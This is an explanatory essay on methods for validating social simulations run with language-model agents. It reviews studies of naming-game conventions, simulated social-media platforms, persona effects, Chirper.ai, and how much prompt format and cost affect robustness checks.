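A model may recognise a game when asked about it without using that knowledge to play. A more direct test is to keep the prompts the same and change which agents interact. Agents in the naming game receive no information about their network, so anything they already know about such games applies equally to a ring and to a fully mixed group. If a mixed group agreed and a ring stayed divided, as happened with people, the difference would have to come from interaction. Flint Ashery and colleagues paired agents only at random and left networks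 to future work.

Researchers can also remove the interaction, as Chuang and colleagues did with opinions. Each agent would receive random answers instead of its partners' real ones. If the agents still agreed, the agreement would come from a preference built into the model, like the one for "A".

Neither test shows where an agent's individual rule came from. To learn that, researchers need a game that the model's training data does not describe. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the letters would help, because the structure of the game would still be recognisable. A newly invented game would work, but researchers would also need to find out how people play it. Methods for detecting memorised material inside a model are far from settled.

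*The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B. A model trained on nothing written after 1950 could not have encountered the naming game in its training data. However, these models are small and might fail to reach a convention simply because they play the game badly.

### Has the simulation identified a mechanism?

Even if the agents' agreement comes from interaction, people may reach theirs in another way. Zhao and colleagues propose a scale for judging how far a simulation goes towards explaining something:

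- **Level 0** has no stated target. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, in which squares on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have.
- **Level 1** reproduces a defined pattern, by any means.
- **Level 2** adds a hypothesis about how the pattern arises and states which parts of the program stand for which parts of the world. Schelling's checkerboard is here.
- **Level 3** adds evidence for the hypothesis, such as the tree rings and soil data behind the model of Long House Valley.

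Beyond these is a level that no model can reach, where nobody could doubt that the simulated mechanism is the real one.

With language models, a level 2 hypothesis includes the assumption that the training data contain the relevant patterns of human behaviour. Researchers have to check this assumption for each subject. Zhao and colleagues found that many papers offer the wrong kind of evidence. In one study, for example, the evidence offered for the simulated spread of fake news was that an agent shares news in keeping with its personality and friendships. But agents that behave convincingly as individuals can still spread rumours unrealistically as a group.

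The scale is hard to apply. When two reviewers rated the same papers, their agreement was only 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they rated agents and groups separately, it rose to 0.50 for agents but only 0.26 for groups. One reviewer put Smallville at level 3 and the other at level 1, in both rounds. Zhao and colleagues therefore turned the scale into a checklist. A paper's level on the scale also indicates little about how good its evidence is. Long House Valley reaches level 3, although Janssen showed that its households added little to a count of good plots.

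The language-model naming game is probably at level 2 as an account of how *people* form conventions. Its agents follow a possible route to agreement, but nobody has shown that people respond to two failures the way Llama does.

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell argue in *Too Human to Model* (2025) that realistic agents can make mechanisms harder to see. They start from the Bass model of how a new product spreads, in which the effect of each number is easy to see. Each year a person adopts the product with probability p because of advertising, or with probability q times the share of their neighbours who already have it. If p is 0.01, q is 0.15 and half the neighbours have the product, the chance of adopting it that year is 1 − 0.99 × 0.925, or 8.4%.

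In one thought experiment, language-model agents replace the simulated people in a model of how a product spreads. One agent, Novy, loves gadgets, and another, Stony, distrusts them. Each step in the model is a year, so a conversation lasting minutes has to represent a year of changing attitudes. Without instructions, the two may keep talking about the weather, so the modeller limits the number of turns and tells them to discuss the product. If the modeller also tells them to count their neighbours and check the price, they are following the original model's rule and no longer need to talk. Stony should stay cautious when Novy invents a shared memory of how well the product worked, but should also be able to change over twenty years. Finally, the modeller has to search a large amount of dialogue for the cause of the group pattern.

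Zeng and colleagues recommend language-model agents where wording and meaning are central, conversations run in real time and roles stay fixed. The naming game avoids most of the dilemmas they describe because its agents only pick letters. This restriction means a four-row table can describe an agent's behaviour, but also that the experiment hardly uses the agents' ability to talk.

Liu and colleagues use matched simulations to try to isolate causes while still letting agents talk to one another. In their simulation of group polarisation, for example, some rules made agents discuss more without making the group's opinions more extreme, so the proposed link between discussion and polarisation did not appear.

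They also tested how many combinations of model and wording are needed to support such conclusions. They compared five rules across 268 combinations in a game where four agents decide how much to pay into a shared project. Samples of eight combinations always identified the leading rule. But with samples of 40, conclusions about which rules had an effect agreed with the full results only 80% of the time.

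The same approach would also work for the naming game. A researcher could add a sentence telling agents to treat both letters alike after two failures, then see whether the groups still favoured M. To learn whether people have a similar bias, the researcher would need to know what human players did after the same sequences of matches and mismatches. An experiment like Centola and Baronchelli's could record this.

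## Simulated social media and the problem of validation

While agents in the naming game only pick letters, language-model agents on a simulated social media platform write posts, repost one another's and choose whom to follow. Researchers build such platforms because companies rarely let outsiders experiment on real ones. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tried six reforms on their simulated platform and found that none solved its main problems. They suggested that these problems may come more from the basic design of social media than from the algorithms that select posts. Later tests have weakened this conclusion and raised doubts about many other simulations that use language models.

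### Five hundred users

Larooij and Törnberg based the personas of their 500 users on the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. Each persona included age, income, religion, party and political views, and a language model added an occupation and hobbies. GPT-4o-mini then made the users' decisions. Each of the 10,000 steps went like this:

1. The program picked a user at random and assembled a feed of ten posts. Five came from accounts the user followed. The other five came from strangers, and the program favoured posts with many reposts.
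2. The user could repost something from the feed or write a post about one of ten news headlines.
3. A user who reposted something saw the author's biography and decided whether to follow the author.

Each user had about 20 turns. Over five runs, three familiar problems of social media appeared. The first was partisan clustering, which Larooij and Törnberg measured with the E–I index:

(E − I) / (E + I)

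where E is the number of ties between people of different parties and I the number within a party. The index averaged −0.84, so only about 8% of follows crossed party lines.

Attention was also very unequal. The most popular user had an average of 203 followers across the five runs, while the mean for all users was about seven. A tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. The Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality from the music experiment, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts.

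Finally, users with more extreme political views attracted slightly more attention, an effect that the sociologist Chris Bail calls the "social media prism". The evidence is thin, because the correlation between partisanship and followers was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation. In one of the five runs, the correlation was 0.01.

In the main version of Larooij and Törnberg's model, half of every feed consisted of strangers' posts, and the program favoured popular ones. Their statement that all this happened without recommendation algorithms is therefore not quite true of that version. Only one of the six reforms removed this ranking by popularity, so that reform is the real test of their statement.

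### Six reforms

The first four reforms in the table changed how the program chose the five posts from strangers. The last two hid information from users.

| Version | Followers of the most popular user | Reposts of the most popular post | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 203 | 243 | |
| Newest posts first | 56 | 57 | Attention much less concentrated, extreme users gained more from being extreme |
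| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | 121 | Attention somewhat less concentrated |
| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | 181 | Little change |
| Favour empathetic and well-reasoned posts | 168 | 180 | E–I index of −0.74, extreme users gained less, attention slightly more unequal overall |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | 169 | More following and reposting |
| Hide biographies | 192 | 200 | Little change |

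When the newest posts came first, the Gini coefficients fell to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts. If users had handed out the same number of follows and reposts at random, the coefficients would have been about 0.21 and 0.50. Ranking by popularity therefore accounts for roughly half of the inequality beyond chance, even though the simulation supposedly had no algorithm.

The partisan clusters, however, were as strong as before. They are the best evidence that social media can go wrong even without an algorithm.

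Larooij and Törnberg made each reform more drastic than any company would accept, so they treat its simulated effect as an upper limit on what the reform could achieve in reality. This holds only if the agents react as people would. If the agents are more partisan than people, they may ignore posts from the other party that many people would have shared.

### The loop between reposts and follows

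Larooij and Törnberg attribute the three problems to an amplifying feedback loop. Suppose Ann reposts something by Bob. Ann's followers see Bob's post even though they don't follow him. Some of them repost it, read his biography and follow him, so they will see his later posts and may repost those too. If users mostly repost people on their own side, Bob's new audience will be mostly on his side.

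Part of this loop comes from the program's rules. According to *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Michailidis and Santos, 2026), agents on the platform consider following someone only after reposting them, so reposts were bound to shape the network. On a real platform, people also follow their friends, or celebrities they have heard about elsewhere.

The rule also strengthens partisan sorting, because every new tie requires two decisions, one to repost and one to follow. Suppose users see equal numbers of posts from both parties and favour their own side by 3.4 to 1 in each decision. Multiplied together, the two preferences favour their own side by about 11.6 to 1, so 92% of follows are within the party, the same as in the simulation. Larooij and Törnberg think the loop would have been hard to capture without language models, but a modeller could write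 these two preferences as two numbers.

### Personas without love and hate

Michailidis and Santos suspected that the personas were causing much of the segregation. One persona they give as an example is a 32-year-old data analyst from California, a strong Democrat who voted for Joe Biden, loves scientists and journalists, and hates Donald Trump and the National Rifle Association. The real respondents had only rated people and groups on a scale, and the program turned a rating above 90 out of 100 into "You love".

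They ran the platform with 500 agents for 5,000 steps, ten times for each version. Half of every feed favoured posts from the opposing party, a reform that had achieved little when Larooij and Törnberg tested it. They then removed three layers of the persona one after another: the lists of loves and hates, the party label, and the 2020 vote. The agents kept their broader views, such as being slightly liberal or worrying about healthcare.

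Removing these details only from the biographies that other users saw made no significant difference, but removing them from the agents' own instructions did. Once the lists and the party label were gone, significantly more ties crossed party lines, and removing the vote continued the trend. The link between partisanship and reposts also became much weaker.

Some of this was inevitable, since an agent that doesn't know its party can hardly favour it. The deleted details were also true of the survey respondents, so removing them doesn't obviously make a persona more accurate. But Michailidis and Santos have reason to distrust the full personas, because agents with them formed almost no ties across party lines, while 20% to 33% of partisan follows on the real Twitter were cross-party. They think the language model treats a description as an instruction. Someone who rates Trump at zero may still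 follow a cousin who likes him, but an agent told "You hate Donald Trump" acts that way all the time.

Michailidis and Santos call their results preliminary, and they tested only one version of the feed. Still, the finding that agents ignore posts from the other party is now weak evidence about people, because the agents had been told whom to hate. The finding that attention becomes concentrated is better supported. Popular users can gain followers through reposts whatever anyone's politics, and attention remained much more unequal than chance would produce, even without ranking. The results still support part of the original conclusion, that reposting and following can concentrate attention and divide users without an algorithm. It is still unknown how far they do so on a real platform and whether a reform would help.

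### A network without people

Chirper.ai is a site like Twitter on which every user is a language-model agent. The chatbot society in the section on opinions was on this site. A human writes a short description of each agent, called a Chirper, and the platform runs it without further human input. The agents have memories and choose whether to post, search, reply or follow. Chirper.ai is a useful comparison because nobody designed it to test a theory about politics.

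*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed about 32,000 Chirpers and seven million posts from April 2023 to May 2024. In some ways the network resembles a human one. Chirpers were almost twice as likely to follow agents whose posts were similar to their own as random ones. About 43% of follows were mutual, much as on human platforms. Chirpers also grew more like the agents they were connected to, with similarity increasing about sixfold in a year. This was true even of 4,805 Chirpers that had no backstory, so shared backstories can't fully explain the increase.

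Hashemi and Macy say that these patterns are consistent with social influence but do not prove it. According to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), the Chirpers ran on a pool of different language models. If the platform replaced some of these models during the year, many agents could have started writing alike without influencing each other.

The differences from human networks are just as informative. In the table, *assortativity* is 0 when agents follow others regardless of group and 1 when they follow only their own group.

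| Measure | Chirper.ai | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
| Assortativity by political side | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Polarisation score (higher is more polarised) | 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.42 |
| Assortativity by toxic posting, at least one toxic post | 0.06 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| Assortativity by toxic posting, at least four toxic posts | 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.23 |

Chirpers with clear views hardly sorted themselves by political side, although they scored as more polarised than people. The political comparison covers only 1,988 agents, of whom 84% were liberal, and leaves out those with moderate scores. This selection may have raised the polarisation score.

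On a platform with two parties of equal size, an E–I index of −0.84 corresponds to an assortativity of 0.84. By this rough conversion, Larooij and Törnberg's users were more segregated than people on Twitter, and the Chirpers were far less segregated. The Chirpers' backstories probably explain much of the difference, since they were more often about topics such as anime, cats and AI than about voting. Political segregation among language-model agents seems to depend on what their creators write about them, so there is no natural level that researchers could discover by simulation.

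Chirpers also drifted from their backstories over time. Michailidis and Santos's worry that agents follow a persona too strictly may therefore apply mainly to short simulations, or to those that repeat the persona in every prompt.

*Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He et al., 2025) compared a larger sample of 65,856 Chirpers with users of Mastodon, a human platform. About 31% of the Chirpers' posts and comments mentioned another account, compared with 3% on Mastodon, but many of these accounts were imaginary. When Zhu and colleagues looked up 232,858 mentions of accounts that were missing from their data, 99.83% matched no existing account. Abusive posts attracted abusive comments at more than eight times the usual rate, largely because the agents repeated the abuse they had just read, which is social influence of a kind but closer to copying than to persuasion.

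Hashemi and Macy also found that an unusually large number of Chirpers in the follow network had between 10 and 25 connections. Earlier studies of platforms with both humans and bots had found similar excesses and attributed them to bots. An observer who checked only that a few accounts are very popular and most are not, as on human platforms, would have missed this.

### Prose, bullet points or a table

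Changing only the layout can matter as much as removing information, as was done in the persona test. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other gets nothing.

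Ye and colleagues gave each agent the persona of a strategic player who wanted as many points as possible, and wrote that persona as plain prose, as a bulleted list and as a table. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less with the bulleted version than with the prose version. With DeepSeek V3.2, the difference was about 1 percentage point.

They also changed the layout of the record of earlier rounds and the wording of the game's instructions, for example by giving them a moral tone. The next table comes from their later paper, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). It shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

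| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Wording of the instructions | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Layout of the game's history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

(For Gemini, only the first figure is statistically significant. DeepSeek's 7.7 is larger than 1 because it compares the two most different of the three formats.)

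GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98% of the time when their persona was written in prose and 23% of the time when it was written in bullet points. Researchers who used different formats would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether strategic agents learn to cooperate. Repeating the run with new random draws would not reveal the problem, because each format gives fairly consistent results.

Interaction can enlarge such a difference. Changing prose to bullet points moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points against opponents with fixed strategies, and by 75 when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Presumably one agent's defection provokes the other's, as one rioter brings in the next. Interaction made the difference smaller with DeepSeek, so testing agents one at a time doesn't show how sensitive the group will be to such changes.

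*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared simulated cooperation with data from people. Different language models produced very different levels of cooperation with the same network and incentives, and their results varied less than people's did.

### The environment needs testing too

Most debates about realism concern the agents, but the designer also decides who meets whom, what each agent sees and which actions are possible. Ye and colleagues tested some of these choices on a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions about regulating AI. The agents could see only their neighbours' posts, and for 15 rounds they posted, replied, reposted or did nothing.

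When the starting network had slightly more ties between like-minded agents, the share of interactions within groups rose from 46% to 54%, even though the agents and their instructions were the same. In the first paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five also increased the segregation of their interactions, while changing how often they were active had no significant effect. In the second, the results for GPT-5.2 were the other way round, so the results of robustness checks also need to be checked.

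Ye and colleagues distinguish results that depend on the starting network from those that depend on whether a group's description uses bullet points. The first kind may still be findings about society, though they hold only for certain networks. The second kind are artefacts, because no real group becomes less cooperative when a researcher reformats a description of it. Larooij and Törnberg's rule about following belongs with the first kind. Researchers could measure how often people on a real platform follow an author whose post they have just shared, and how often they find the author in some other way. Better language models won't provide those measurements, however well they imitate individuals.

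### How researchers check their simulations

In their review of 35 simulations with language-model agents, Larooij and Törnberg found that 15 relied entirely on subjective checks and 22 used them as the main check. Such checks include asking people whether the agents seem believable, or noting that a result looks like a well-known social pattern. In some studies the judge was another language model. Roughly half of the studies did make some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg consider an improvement on older agent-based models. But most relied on a single run. (One person classified all 35 studies, and some of the classifications are a matter of judgement.)

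They make three demands of a good check:

- **It should fit the model's purpose.** If a simulation is meant to show how an algorithm affects sharing, the researcher should check when agents share things. Whether their posts sound human is beside the point.
- **It should use outside evidence.** This means data from people, or experiments whose design the researchers had registered in advance.
- **The result should be robust.** It should hold over repeated runs and, where possible, when the main settings change.

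Their own platform meets these demands only in part. They ran each version five times and repeated the main one with two other language models, which is better than most studies in their review. They also looked at the right outcomes by tracking who follows and reposts whom. But their main outside evidence was that the results resembled well-known problems of social media. This is one of the subjective checks they warn about, and it is especially weak here because a language model has probably read about echo chambers. They didn't compare the share of ties between parties with real data, which Michailidis and Santos later did.

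Meeting all of these demands together is also harder than meeting any one of them. Smallville's agents were believable, which was enough for a demonstration but not for a theory of how news spreads. GPT-5.2 cooperated when its persona was written in prose, a result that would hold across repeated runs but not if the format changed. And a simulation may match human data for the wrong reason, as the models of marching locusts matched locust data.

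### The price of a robustness check

Cost is one reason researchers skip these checks. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of 100 agents that each interact ten times per step for 100 steps, which takes 100 × 10 × 100 = 100,000 calls to a language model. If each call has 100 tokens (pieces of words) of input and 100 of output, one run uses ten million of each.

The price of a run is therefore ten times the sum of the input and output prices per million tokens. In June 2025, OpenAI charged $0.10 for input and $0.40 for output with its cheapest model, GPT-4.1 nano, so a run cost $5. With the full GPT-4.1, at $2 and $8, a run cost $100.

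A modest robustness check tries ten values for each of two settings and runs each combination ten times, which makes 1,000 runs. At those prices it cost $5,000 with the cheap model and $100,000 with the better one. (The review says half a million dollars for the latter, but 1,000 × $100 is $100,000.)

Even so, 100 tokens is very short for a prompt that has to contain a persona, some memories and a feed. With 2,000 tokens of input per call, a run with GPT-4.1 would have cost $480. Hegselmann and Krause used 2,000 runs to find out how simulated opinions depended on ε in their model, which only had to compute averages. At $480 each, that many runs with GPT-4.1 would have cost $960,000.

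Lower prices help, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly. Three persona formats, three wordings and four language models make 36 combinations, or 1,080 runs with 30 repetitions of each. Larooij and Törnberg's platform took several hours per run, so time limited them as much as money. Letting similar agents share answers, as in the simulations of Chicago and New York, reduces the number of calls but adds another assumption to test.

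### The case for simulating anyway

Supporters of the method don't claim that these problems are solved. In 2025 Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues published a position paper whose title calls language-model simulations "a promising research method". One practical argument for these simulations is that the alternatives are also poor. Experiments with real users are slow and expensive and can do harm, and platforms have restricted researchers' access to data. Older agent-based models are cheap to run, but their agents can't process the text of posts.

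In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful simulation to study how to get people to engage with reliable news. They created 15,000 agents, each with an age, gender, education and name, and gave each one 20 feeds of 40 real tweets. The agents could like, comment, repost or follow. The researchers randomly assigned them to an ordinary feed or one of four altered feeds.

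| Feed | News actions per agent and step | Share of all actions that involved news |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.23 | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two added, apparently posted by celebrities | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Two added, in first and third place | 1.62 | 40.8% |

Li and colleagues then compared the first two treatments with a 2024 experiment by Yu and colleagues, which had increased the share of news in real people's feeds. For each study, they divided the rise in the share of engagement with news by the rise in the share of news in the feed. Two extra news posts out of 40 raised the share of news by about 5 percentage points and the share of engagement with news by 6.5 points, a ratio of roughly 1.3. For four extra posts, the ratio was about 1.1. Li and colleagues report that the human experiment had an effect in the same direction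 and a similar ratio.

This is the kind of outside evidence that Larooij and Törnberg ask for, because it tests the effect of an intervention, not just how the platform looks. But the human experiment measured how much news people watched, while the agents liked and reposted it. Nobody has checked the most striking result, the effect of putting news at the top, against people in the same way.

That result is also the one most likely to come from the language model. Position matters to people because they may stop scrolling before they reach the thirtieth post. The agents received all 40 posts in one prompt and had no reason to stop reading. Ye and colleagues cite several studies in which language models' answers changed with the order of the options. Li and colleagues could test for this by shuffling the order of the posts in the prompt while keeping each post's stated rank.

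They also dropped the 1,165 agents that never did anything. If each of the five groups started with about 3,000 agents, the group with the ordinary feed lost about 550 and the others lost between 120 and 175 each. Dropping inactive agents raises a group's average, and the ordinary-feed group lost the most, so the other groups' averages probably look slightly smaller relative to that group's than they were. Many people on real platforms read and never click, and a reform has to work on them too.

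Li and colleagues propose using simulations only to choose which ideas to test on people. Ye and colleagues similarly propose that the checks a simulation needs should depend on its use. A simulation used to suggest a hypothesis needs modest checks, one used to identify a mechanism needs stronger ones, and one used to recommend a policy needs the strongest. Larooij and Törnberg also think the method may be most useful early on, for trying out ideas.

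Using simulations to choose which reforms to test is sensible, but it can lead researchers to drop an idea because of a flaw in the simulation. A team that had used Larooij and Törnberg's original personas would have dropped the idea of showing people more posts from the other party, perhaps only because its agents had instructions to hate that party's leaders. Before discarding an idea, researchers should at least rerun the simulation with a different persona format, a second language model and less extreme descriptions. They could then test the surviving ideas, such as moving news to the top of the feed, with a browser extension that reorders real people's feeds.
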